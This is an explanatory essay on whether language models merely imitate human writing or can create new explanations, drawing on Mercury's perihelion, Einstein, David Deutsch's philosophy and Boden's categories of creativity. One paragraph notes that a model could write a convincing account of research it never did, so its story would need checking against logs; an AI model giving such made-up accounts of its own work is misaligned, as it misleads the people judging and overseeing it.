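# General imitators and general creative problem solvers in artificial intelligence

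## What it means to imitate, to predict and to create

A general imitator is a system that can reproduce the kinds of output people have produced in any field. A general creative problem solver can find solutions or explanations in any field that nobody has produced before. Neither phrase is a settled technical term. The contrast comes up most often in discussions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers begin building these models by training them to predict human writing, and researchers disagree about how far such models can go beyond what people have written. Some agree with the physicist David Deutsch that only something that makes explanations can create anything. Others think that an imitator can make discoveries once something tests its ideas, or that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability.

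A problem from the history of astronomy helps to distinguish these positions. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so the point nearest the Sun (the perihelion) moves forward. Seen from Earth, it advances about 5,600 arcseconds a century, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes about 5,026 of these arcseconds to the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and about 532 to the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory of gravity does not account for the remaining 43 or so. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that Urbain Le Verrier discovered this discrepancy in 1859 and put it at 38 arcseconds a century, and that Simon Newcomb's 1882 recalculation gave 42.95.

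Three hypothetical computer programs, working in the 1890s on the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, illustrate the difference between imitating, predicting and creating. The first imitates published accounts, so it suggests an unseen planet near the Sun, which astronomers had named Vulcan, and its output reads like competent astronomy. The second predicts the drift by fitting a formula to it, as the American astronomer Asaph Hall did by hand. Newton's force falls off as 1/r², and Hall found that replacing the exponent 2 with 2.00000016 yields the missing 43 arcseconds per century. The third creates a new theory that accounts for the 43 arcseconds by describing gravity as the curvature of space and time.

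Hall's formula and Einstein's theory give the same number for Mercury but reach it differently. Under a force of 1/r^(2+δ), a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians per revolution. With Hall's δ, that is about 0.104 arcseconds, or 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 revolutions Mercury makes in a century. Because πδ doesn't depend on the size of the orbit, every planet's orbit would have to turn by the same angle per revolution, and the Earth's would turn by about 10 arcseconds a century. In general relativity, the angle per revolution is 6πGM/(c²a(1−e²)), where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e is its eccentricity. This angle shrinks as the orbit grows, and for the Earth it adds up to just under 4 arcseconds a century. The formula has no adjustable parameters, since physicists measure G, M, c, a and e by other means. Berche and Medina note that Hall's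 exponent spoiled the results for the other planets. In *Relativity*, his popular book on the theory, Einstein complained that people had devised the classical repairs only to explain Mercury's motion.

Einstein used Mercury's drift to test his theory of gravity and did not fit the theory to it. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe about 50 pages of scratch calculations, most of them from June 1913, in which he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what an early draft of the theory implied for Mercury. The draft accounted for only 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued with the draft for two more years. On 18 November 1915 he presented a value of 43 arcseconds from his new equations, when astronomers put the unexplained drift at 45 ± 5. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*,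 conclude that he did not build general relativity from data about Mercury. That seems right, though Janssen and Renn also cite a letter in which Einstein listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for abandoning the draft.

### What "imitation" can mean

Someone who calls an AI system an imitator may be talking about how developers trained it, about the process that produces its output, or about whether the output is new. A system can be an imitator in one of these senses but not in the others.

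AI Feynman, a program that searches for formulas to fit a table of numbers, is not imitative in its training or its process. Its output was still old, because the equations it is known for had already been printed in the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, as Shalyt and colleagues recount. Conversely, *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, spotted a pattern in a series of expressions and derived a new formula in theoretical physics, although its training began with predicting human text.

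The output alone also doesn't settle which process produced it. A program that printed Einstein's field equations in the 1890s would have made one of the great discoveries in physics, but one that prints them today has most likely learned them from a textbook. Franceschelli and Musolesi base their whole analysis on this point. They separate a "functionalist" question, whether the product has the observable marks of creativity, from an "ontological" one about the process and the maker behind it. In their view, current systems pass the functionalist test at its less demanding levels but lack important parts of what the ontological one requires. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is creative, because one is judging its output and the other is judging how it produced that output.

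### How developers build a language model

A language model takes a piece of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. In the long first stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to make this loss as small as they can:

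L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

The sum runs over every token in the text. Suppose a sentence reads "the unexplained part of Mercury's advance is about 43 arcseconds". The token "43" adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms) if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Confident errors add a lot to the loss, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which human writers continue such a text.

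That last property is what makes people speak of imitation. Suppose that in an archive from the 1890s nine out of ten passages that start to explain Mercury's drift go on to name Vulcan. A model with the lowest attainable loss on that archive will give Vulcan a probability of nine in ten after such an opening. The loss measures agreement with astronomers' writing, and Mercury itself never enters it. (How much a model has to work out in order to predict astronomers well is another matter, and a disputed one.)

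Roboticists have long called this kind of training behavioural cloning. They record what an expert did in each situation and train a system to give the same choices a high probability, with no signal of whether those choices succeeded. Pretraining has the same form, with the preceding text as the situation and the next token as the choice. Supervised instruction tuning, which usually follows pretraining, also has this form but uses a smaller, curated set of instructions and good responses. The loss function gives a worked solution containing an error the same weight as a correct one. Cloning also gives poor guidance in situations unlike those recorded. For example, careful drivers rarely steer into a ditch, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting out of one.

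Reinforcement learning brings in a signal of success. The model produces several answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a check on correctness. One common recipe, GRPO, appears in Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*. It gives each answer in a group the advantage

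A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r is the answer's score. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nothing in this arithmetic refers to what a person would have written. But if all four answers are wrong they are all equally average, the advantages vanish, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Some answer has to succeed by luck or by prior skill before the algorithm has anything to reinforce, and in practice the prior skill comes from the imitation stages.

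The last ingredient comes in after training, when a product uses the model. An evaluator, meaning anything that scores or checks candidate ideas, can screen what the model generates before it reaches the user. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe coding agents that write a program, test it, feed the error messages back to the model and return a result only once the program meets every requirement. Unlike reinforcement learning, which changes what a model tends to produce, a check at this stage determines which outputs are kept, and the model's weights may stay fixed throughout.

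Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, thinks that saying such a system "just" predicts the next token confuses a training objective with a deployed system. Instruction tuning and RLHF alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and a product that combines the model with tools and feedback can act as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still a prediction. Franceschelli and Musolesi are more pessimistic. They argue that an agent can write new tools for itself but stays under human limits, because a probabilistic model of human language writes those tools. However, they allow that fine-tuning may push a model away from the human pattern it first learned, and reinforcement learning against a correctness check is fine-tuning of this kind. How far it pushes the model has to be measured by experiment, since it can't be inferred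 from the pretraining loss.

### Novelty, value and Boden's categories

New output alone is almost worthless as evidence of creativity, because picking words at random from a dictionary can also produce new sentences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens, and people have written down a tiny fraction of them. A language model can produce a new one on demand because the software samples from the model's probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable continuation. Developers can also flatten these probabilities so that rarer tokens appear more often. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample.

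Psychologists' standard definition of creativity therefore requires effectiveness as well as originality. A creative idea must be new or unusual, and it must also be useful, correct or otherwise fit for its purpose (Runco and Jaeger, 2012). The philosopher Margaret Boden requires ideas to be new, surprising and valuable. Value is necessary because an idea can be clever but wrong, as the Vulcan hypothesis was when astronomers proposed a planet that did not exist.

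Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the mind that has them (psychological creativity, or P-creativity) from ideas that nobody in history has had before (historical creativity, or H-creativity). A student who works out a known theorem unaided is only P-creative. Albalak and colleagues argue that the two notions are converging for language models, because the more human writing a model is trained on, the fewer existing ideas are new to it. They still study P-creativity because, except in special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics, checking whether an idea is historically new would require searching everything anyone has ever thought.

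One way around the difficulty is to withhold a known discovery from a system and test whether the system can make it again. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as reported in HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes rediscovery of known breakthroughs as a general test. A system that passed would be P-creative in taking a step that was once H-creative. The choice of year matters because Einstein had the idea in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, and published it soon afterwards. An archive ending in 1911 would therefore leave out the finished theory but include one of its founding principles.

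Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they relate to what came before. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The Vulcan hypothesis is an example. Le Verrier had already explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune, and the hypothesis applied the same kind of explanation to Mercury. Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an existing conceptual space, the set of possibilities that a field's rules allow. For example, soon after the Mercury paper, the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild sent Einstein an exact solution of his equations for a single point mass, for which Einstein had found only an approximation. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can think what they could not think before. General relativity did this to the idea of gravity as a force acting across a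 fixed space.

The categories overlap. Schwarzschild's solution was found within Einstein's framework, yet it led to black holes and horizons, and Shalyt and colleagues cite it as a particular solution that changed how physicists understand the theory it came from. Still, most sceptics about AI creativity think AI's limit lies somewhere near Boden's last category, transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that language-model agents are capable of combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity, though they concede that they know of no systematic way to test for it.

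Training a model on past creative successes makes it more likely to repeat them, but a repeated success is no longer new. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox. To avoid it, they leave the answering model unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train a second model to write a short text that steers it. Out of 64 answers per question, the steered model gave an average of 22.8 that were novel, good and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly. Answers counted as novel if they were distant from a set of reference answers, and another model judged their quality, so the result concerns variety in everyday responses, which is quite different from the Mercury example. It does suggest that rewarding a system for repeating a way of working has different effects from rewarding it for repeating a finished product.

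### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Doubt about whether machines can create is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

Alan Turing took up her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the Turing test. He replied that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could learn, and that her words about one engine did not show that no machine could. He added that people may be in no better position, since nobody can be sure that their own original work did not simply grow out of what they were taught. If the objection means that a machine can never surprise us, Turing answered that machines often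 surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the objection rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, which is to suppose that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

The reply from surprise is probably the weakest of these. A result that surprises a mathematician working in a hurry is new to him, but this doesn't show that it is H-creative, or anything about the process inside the machine. The point about consequences is stronger, because someone can write down every rule of a system and still not know most of what follows from it. Turing also sketched a "child machine" that people would educate partly by rewards and punishments. Lovelace's wording does not cover such a machine, or a language model, because nobody knows how to write out the rules it ends up following. Her objection still applies in a changed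 form. Nobody tells a language model, step by step, how to produce its sentences, but perhaps it can only produce what people already knew how to write.

### Search without explanation

Hall's exponent fits neither side of the contrast drawn so far between a machine that repeats and a mind that originates. No earlier author had proposed it, so a program that found it would not be repeating anything, and it worked for Mercury. But it came with no explanation of why gravity should fall off in that way. A system can produce something new and useful without any explanation of why it works, by generating variants and keeping the ones that pass a test, as evolution does.

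Shalyt and colleagues place this kind of result in a rough history of physics. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles (pattern prediction), Kepler found equations that fitted planetary positions (phenomenological laws), and Newton and Einstein deduced such laws from principles. They argue that AI has moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa looked for explicit formulas, whereas the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather, predict extremely well without producing laws. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI discovery that successfully used a new principle or invented a new mathematical framework. They admit that the history is approximate. Kepler believed he was explaining the heavens, and Maxwell reached his equations using an imaginary model of whirling vortices that physicists later abandoned.

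A model can predict well without having learned the laws that explain what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories well, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A few examples should have been enough if the model had based its predictions on Newton's mechanics, but its force predictions were poor. The formula that best summarised them was a nonsensical law of gravitation, and the formula changed when a different slice of the data was used.

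Such networks may not be limited to fitting curves. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the earlier experiment's division of each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, which meant that neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. With continuous coordinates and some noise in the training data, a transformer learned to fit Kepler's ellipses. When they also restricted its input to the immediate past, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces. The restriction is mild, but the researchers took it from the known form of Newton's law, in which the next position depends only on the current and previous ones, so they were guiding the network towards an explanation they already had.

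Someone else can also explain an unexplained find later. Shalyt and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, that came from Anthropic's model Fable. The construction was opaque at first, but others later analysed it and restated it in geometric terms that people could follow. The word "creative" does little to settle whether the credit for understanding belongs to the search, the later analysis or both.

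In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that a search of this kind could not have reached general relativity. He distinguishes induction (finding a rule that fits many cases), deduction (working out what a rule implies) and abduction (inventing a hypothesis that would explain something surprising). Newton's theory was so accurate, he says, that a system driven by prediction error would have found almost nothing to correct. In his view, a system driven to compress its data would sooner have added a planet like Vulcan to Newton's theory than adopted a geometry that complicates everything before simplifying it.

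The point about patching is persuasive, since astronomers did exactly that for decades, but the point about the missing signal is less convincing. The 43 arcseconds were small, but they are about 45 times their own uncertainty in the figures that Berche and Medina give, and even on the rougher estimate of 1915 the gap was nine times its margin of error. A program scoring theories by their fit to Mercury's orbit would therefore have had a clear signal. But that signal would not have been enough to choose between theories, because Vulcan, a changed exponent and curved spacetime could each remove the error. Einstein had other grounds for choosing, including the clash between Newton's instantaneous action at a distance and the field theories of electromagnetism. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the literature for contradictions might have noticed that clash. This would have given the AI a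 reason to look for a new theory, but it would still have had to come up with one.

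## The view that only a maker of explanations is creative

David Deutsch thinks creativity consists of coming up with theories like Einstein's, not fitting formulas to data. Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, wrote *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book about how people create knowledge. A year later he applied its ideas to AI in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine Aeon. He thinks AI programs are useful and improving but are not becoming creative. Most of his account of knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing and then finding the errors in their guesses.

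### Persephone and the tilted axis

Deutsch's 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation* defines an explanation as a claim about something unseen that accounts for what people see. By this definition, the ancient Greeks had an explanation of winter. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnapped Persephone, goddess of spring, and released her on condition that she return to him regularly. Each year magic compels her to go back, and her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, is so sad that the land turns cold and barren.

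Deutsch argues that such myths can be tested, contrary to a common objection. If Demeter's sadness causes winter, winter must come to the whole Earth at once, so news of the seasons in Australia would have refuted the story. But the Greeks could easily have repaired it, for instance by having Demeter push the heat from her surroundings into the other hemisphere. Deutsch also makes up a rival myth, in which Persephone escapes and comes back every spring to take revenge on Hades, cooling his realm with spring air and driving its heat up to the surface. The rival fits the seasons equally well but contradicts the original on almost everything else.

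The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4 degrees and keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the Sun, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. At a latitude of 50 degrees north, the midday Sun is 63.4 degrees above the horizon in midsummer and 16.6 degrees in midwinter. The heat reaching each square metre of ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, so, ignoring the atmosphere, the ground gets about three times as much at midday in June as in December. The same tilt determines how far from the equator the Sun can be directly overhead, and where it does not rise in midwinter. Nobody could change the tilt to correct one of these results without making the others wrong, and no angle could give both hemispheres summer at the same time. Deutsch calls a good explanation like this "hard to vary" because every detail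 is needed to explain the facts.

Hall's exponent for Mercury is easy to vary. If the unexplained drift had been 50 arcseconds, a slightly larger exponent would have fit it, whereas general relativity would have been wrong. Deutsch is equally critical of forecasts without an explanation. In his view, someone who predicts that a statistical trend will continue but can't say what causes it is telling you that "a wizard did it". He told KERA (2011), a Texas radio station, that the search for hard-to-vary explanations also drives progress in art, morality and political philosophy.

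However, Deutsch gives no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. The judgement depends on what else people believe. A Greek who took the characters of the gods for granted might have found the marriage contract less arbitrary than a modern reader does. Scientists who share most of their background knowledge can tolerate this dependence, but it makes it difficult to write a program that scores theories by his standard.

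### The argument about AI, step by step

Deutsch doesn't present his case as a formal proof, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can derive an explanatory theory from data.
2. People guess theories and then criticise the guesses, using arguments and experiments.
3. People can do this without limit, so nothing explicable is beyond them in principle.
4. A program that pursues a given goal does not do this.
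5. Making such programs better is therefore no progress towards AGI.

By AGI he means a program that can create explanations as people do, and he would count it as a person.

**Theories and data.** Evidence rarely looks like the thing it is evidence for. Deutsch says in his talk that the decisive evidence for curved spacetime was a photograph of an eclipse in which a dot was slightly out of place, and the photograph does not contain a theory of gravity. Data can also fit more than one theory, as Mercury's drift did. Deutsch's example in "Creative Blocks" is weaker. He recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, and feeling no surprise when one began with 20. A statistical learner that had seen only those two digits would not have predicted the change, but one given whole dates and some experience of counting could have expected it, as he did.

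Deutsch has also worked on a theorem by Popper and David Miller, a subject of Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. Take a hypothesis h and some evidence e. The statement "h or not e" is the weakest claim that yields h when combined with e, and Popper and Miller treated it as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. When e turns out to be true, the probability of this part falls by

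P(not h | e) × P(not e)

Suppose h implies e, and the two start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Learning e doubles the probability of h to 0.4, but lowers the probability of "h or not e" from 0.7 to 0.4. Popper and Miller took "h or not e" to be what h says beyond e, and concluded that evidence never supports what a theory says beyond that evidence. The algebra is right, but it is less clear that "h or not e" captures this extra content, because it is true whenever e is false, whatever h says about the world. The theorem also concerns how far evidence supports a theory, not where the theory came from.

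So the claim about data holds, but it supports less than Deutsch wants. It shows that any learner, human or machine, must bring to the data a range of possible theories and a preference among them. On Deutsch's view nobody can derive a theory from data, so if a neural network ever comes to contain one, it will have got there some other way. Developers do train networks by repeatedly changing them in whatever direction lowers the error, which is at least related to Popper's trial and error. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) answers a similar point about Bayesian updating, the practice of revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives, by saying that it can only tune or choose among existing guesses. That is fair when someone has written down a short list of hypotheses, but a large network can represent so many different functions that it seems a stretch to call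 them all existing guesses.

"Guessing and criticising" is a good description of what Einstein did with Mercury, but it doesn't explain how a guess is produced. Deutsch concedes that nobody is close to knowing what brains do when they create ideas (abridged version of his Aeon essay, Oxford Martin School, 2012). If the mechanism is unknown, it is hard to be confident that a particular machine lacks it.

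**No limit to what people can explain.** Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can create and understand any explanation. He argues that their hardware doesn't limit them, since a brain is a universal computer that can run any program given enough time and memory, and people can add to both with technology. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans in one literacy survey could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributed such failures to people's software, meaning their ideas, culture and interests. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's work and would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said Hall never will because he doesn't want it enough to learn it, though nothing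 in his brain's hardware prevents him.

But universal hardware doesn't guarantee universal software. A chess engine also runs on a universal computer, and Deutsch would not say that it can explain anything. For the software, he relies on a further argument, that "this is beyond human understanding" is always a bad explanation because anyone could say it about anything. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic but critical essay on the book, gives another version: things outside the range of human understanding would affect things inside it, so if anything were inexplicable, everything would be. That inference seems hasty, because Newton's theory explained a great deal about falling apples when nobody understood curved spacetime.

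This part of the argument needs more support, but the conclusion about AI hardly depends on it. Even if people could explain only some things, AI programs that explained nothing would still lack an ability that people have.

Deutsch's argument relies mostly on programs with given goals, and his main example is the chess engine. A chess game has far too many possible continuations to search, and he says that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program more tightly to those likely to lead to checkmate. Unlike a person, the engine can't decide halfway through to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a new game. Deutsch thinks this narrowness is exactly what makes it good at chess.

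The description in Deutsch's essay, which came out three years before ChatGPT, fits chess engines better than it fits language models. Pretraining on human writing covers law, cooking and particle physics, and developers made their models more capable partly by widening the range of subjects the models could write about.

Deutsch also argues that nobody can specify creativity in advance. In the original *Creative blocks* he imagines asking programmers for a program that produces new explanations of dark matter. If they test it against a list of acceptable explanations, none of those is new, because somebody had to think of them to write the list. He is right about lists, but some tests don't need one. A program that checks mathematical proofs will accept a valid proof that nobody has ever written down. Explanations of dark matter are harder to test, because a program could check each one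 against the astronomical data and still accept many bad ones, like the nonexistent planet Vulcan that was once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Deutsch's argument is therefore strongest where success means a good explanation, and much weaker where a machine can check the answer.

In *David Deutsch* (2023), an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch compares people with evolution, which produces new things but can't explain them. Bombardier beetles squirt boiling water at their enemies. This ability could evolve gradually, since squirting cold water is some use and squirting warm water is a bit more. No species has evolved the ability to make a campfire, because half a campfire is no use. People could think of the whole fire before any part of it worked. The example shows why some searches get stuck, but not every program with a goal has this limit. To find a win several moves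 ahead, chess engines routinely search through positions in which they have given up a piece.

**No progress towards AGI.** In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and in 2023 he told Naval that AI was, if anything, moving away from AGI. Long Now Foundation's *Life Intelligence Consciousness* finds his belief that creative AI must wait for a theory of general intelligence more defensible than the claims of older AI researchers who thought they already had one. But another of his arguments counts against the claim that there has been no progress. He argues that the missing idea may be small, because people can create explanations and apes can't, although their DNA differs very little. If a small change turned an ape's brain into an explainer's, the ape's brain already contained most of what was needed, so someone who built its equivalent would have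 made a lot of progress.

### Why imitation may need creativity

Deutsch also thinks that people can't imitate one another's complex behaviour without creativity. In his example, a learner watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. The learner sees only movements. To make a fire later, with different wood in a different place, she has to work out what each movement was for, and which ones, such as a cough, had no purpose. She guesses an explanation and corrects it when the fire doesn't light, and in this way re-creates the idea for herself. Deutsch thinks that children learn the meanings of words in the same way.

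Apes also imitate, but in his account they do so by recognising actions they already know how to perform and learning the order in which these tend to come. He relies on Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he reads as showing that apes learn useful behaviour from each other without understanding its purpose.

This led Deutsch to an unusual theory about how creativity evolved. For hundreds of thousands of years people invented almost nothing, so hardly anyone in a typical generation benefited from an invention. He concludes that the advantages of preserving a culture, rather than those of innovation, must have driven the evolution of the human brain. In his account, people used their creativity to learn traditions exactly, and their societies punished them for using it on anything else.

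The theory is ingenious but mostly conjecture, and some experiments on children fit it awkwardly. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a transparent box, including some steps that visibly did nothing. The children copied those steps, while the chimpanzees left them out. The better imitators were apparently paying less attention to what each action was for, although Deutsch could answer that the children had guessed that the adult must have a reason.

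If Deutsch is right about imitation, a general imitator is hard to distinguish from a general creative problem solver. A system that could imitate anything people do would have to do more than reproduce the papers that physicists have already written. It would also have to learn an unfamiliar way of working from a few demonstrations, in cases where copying surface behavior fails. On Deutsch's account only an explainer can do that, so a fully general imitator would also be a creator.

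Deutsch avoids this conclusion about existing machines by denying that they imitate in the relevant sense. In 2019 he wrote that no AI could imitate new complex behaviours. This claim is harder to defend now that language models can follow many unfamiliar procedures after seeing a few examples in a prompt. He could still say that they do it as apes do, by relating familiar elements statistically, and the models' output alone would not show whether he was right.

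Deutsch's history of creativity raises a more awkward problem for the claim about given goals. In his account, natural selection favoured brains that copied their elders accurately, yet the result was a species that could work out why stars shine. A narrow pressure can therefore produce a system with broader abilities. Pretraining also rewards accurate copying, in this case of writing. It doesn't follow that pretraining will produce explainers, since evolution worked on living animals over an immense time, and apes under their own pressures never became explainers. But the fact that a system was trained to imitate doesn't show that it only imitates.

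### The cat on the countertop

Patel asked Deutsch about a cat that wants to get through a door. It climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, although it has never seen a cat or person open a door that way. Patel said this looked like a conjecture followed by an experiment, and the cat seemed to have at least a bounded form of creativity. If bounded creativity exists, human creativity might be bounded too.

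Deutsch was not persuaded. He argued that a wolf can run through an arrangement of trees no wolf has ever seen because its genes contain a very sophisticated program for turning what it sees into movement. Another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. A cat whose program lets it jump onto branches might well jump onto a handle. But a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, because it has no idea of making things temporarily worse to get out. He said that telling a frightening story round a campfire is creative and chasing a rabbit is not, even though the story takes much less programming.

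Deutsch's answer explains why coping with new circumstances is poor evidence of creativity, since a thermostat also works on days that have never happened before. But the answer is too easy to use. Anyone can attribute any clever thing an animal does to a sophisticated enough program, and a determined sceptic could do the same with a physicist. A better answer would say what such a program could not do. The dog in the bush is a start, but Deutsch immediately adds that evolution could easily have given dogs the missing ability.

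Whether creativity comes in degrees matters for how language models are judged. Deutsch treats it as all-or-nothing, like a computer's ability to run every program. He told Naval that once a program "can do the basic thing, it can do everything". If so, a model that created even one real explanation would be an AGI, so people would have reason to doubt any single apparent success. If Patel is right, a model might create explanations in one field and only repeat them in another, and people could credit it with the ones it created without first deciding whether it was a person.

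### Altman's question about GPT-8

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, put a case of this kind to Deutsch in September 2025. According to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Altman was on stage at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin and had named *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book when his host surprised him by bringing Deutsch in by video from Oxford. As quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*, Altman imagined that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose this one. Its answers would still look like the output of a language model.

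Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* gives his reasons. He said that people know other people are general intelligences by telling their stories, and that thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Turning a prompt into an output is mechanical by comparison.

The story is worth asking for as well as the theory, because a program could in principle arrive at the right equations as Hall arrived at his exponent, by adjusting something until it fitted. But a language model is trained on many scientific memoirs and could write a convincing one about work it never did, so somebody would have to check the story against records of what the system had tried. Historians do this with people. Einstein's scratch calculations with Besso are better evidence of how he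 treated Mercury than anything he said decades later, and a machine's logs might be better still.

The demand that the machine choose its own problem is more questionable. A doctoral student who solves a problem that her supervisor gave her has still created something. Deutsch links choosing a problem to explaining something because he regards goals as ideas like any others, to be invented and improved along the way. Einstein did have to decide that reconciling gravity with his special theory of relativity, which rules out the instantaneous pull in Newton's theory, was worth years of his life. But choosing a problem and explaining something are separate achievements, and a machine could manage one without the other.

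### Can any test count against the view?

Critics complain that no one could show whether a machine has the kind of creativity Deutsch describes. He gives them some grounds for this. He writes that an AGI, unlike any other program, has no fixed criterion of successful output, and that an exam in disobedience would be a paradox. The Turing test needs a judge who can think, and he sees no reason to think that a program gets closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judge in doubt. Like Turing, he expects people to recognize an AGI when they see one.

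Deutsch told Naval that he would take seriously a program that someone had set to play chess and that said it preferred checkers, when nobody had told it about checkers. A plea not to be switched off wouldn't count if a programmer had written it in, as Deutsch himself once did in a program for a home computer. This test is hard to apply to language models, because their training text covers checkers, tennis, lawsuits and rebellion. If a model states a preference that no programmer wrote, the preference may or may not come from that text, and it's hard to see how anyone could tell from conversation alone.

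Judging by performance has its own difficulties. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes the conclusion of a commentary in *Nature* that AGI has arrived. The commentary's argument is that language models meet the standard people use to credit one another with general intelligence. Salvaggio replies that engineers built these systems to produce the signs of intelligence, so using the same signs to evaluate them is circular. This objection is close to Deutsch's worry about tests, but it is a poor reason to ignore everything the systems do.

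The charge of untestability is partly unfair. Deutsch rejects a fixed pass mark, but in answering Altman he named a result that would change his mind. He also believes that every interesting problem is soluble, and he told Patel that this is a philosophical theory, which people can criticise by argument but no experiment could refute. That is reasonable for a theory of knowledge, but the claim that a particular language model does not create explanations should be open to evidence.

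Deutsch made a claim of that sort in 2023, when he told Naval that anyone who talks to one of these programs for a while will see that it is "just regurgitating stuff that it's been told". Naval added that the person who picks the best answer out of several is doing the intelligent part. Followers of Deutsch and Hall tend to answer critics by appealing to the theory of knowledge. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post by a convert to Deutsch's views who also draws on Hall's critique of the AI forecast AI 2027, argues that the issue is people's mistaken ideas about knowledge, prediction and personhood, not chips or scaling. More prediction won't help if prediction can never amount to understanding. But the critics are asking whether a system trained to predict can come to understand, so repeating the principle doesn't answer them.

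Naval's point about selection is more useful because it shows where to look. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem in mathematics. The model supplied the main idea, and mathematicians checked it. A defender of Deutsch can fairly say that a person chose the problem and that a proof may settle a question without explaining much, but would find it harder to argue that the model was regurgitating. The idea may have combined published methods, but so do most of the ideas that mathematicians publish, and if "remix" covers those too, it no longer separates machines from people. Anyone who wants to keep the word would have to say in advance what a remixer could not produce. Deutsch has agreed that quantum gravity with a true story attached would convince him, but that doesn't settle how to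 judge a great deal of lesser work.

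## The view that imitation becomes discovery when ideas are tested

Naval suggested that picking the best of several answers is the intelligent part of the work. If he is right, a machine might do the picking too. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks some machines already do. He thinks imitation alone never discovers anything, but a system that generates ideas, tests them and keeps the good ones can be fully creative.

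### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

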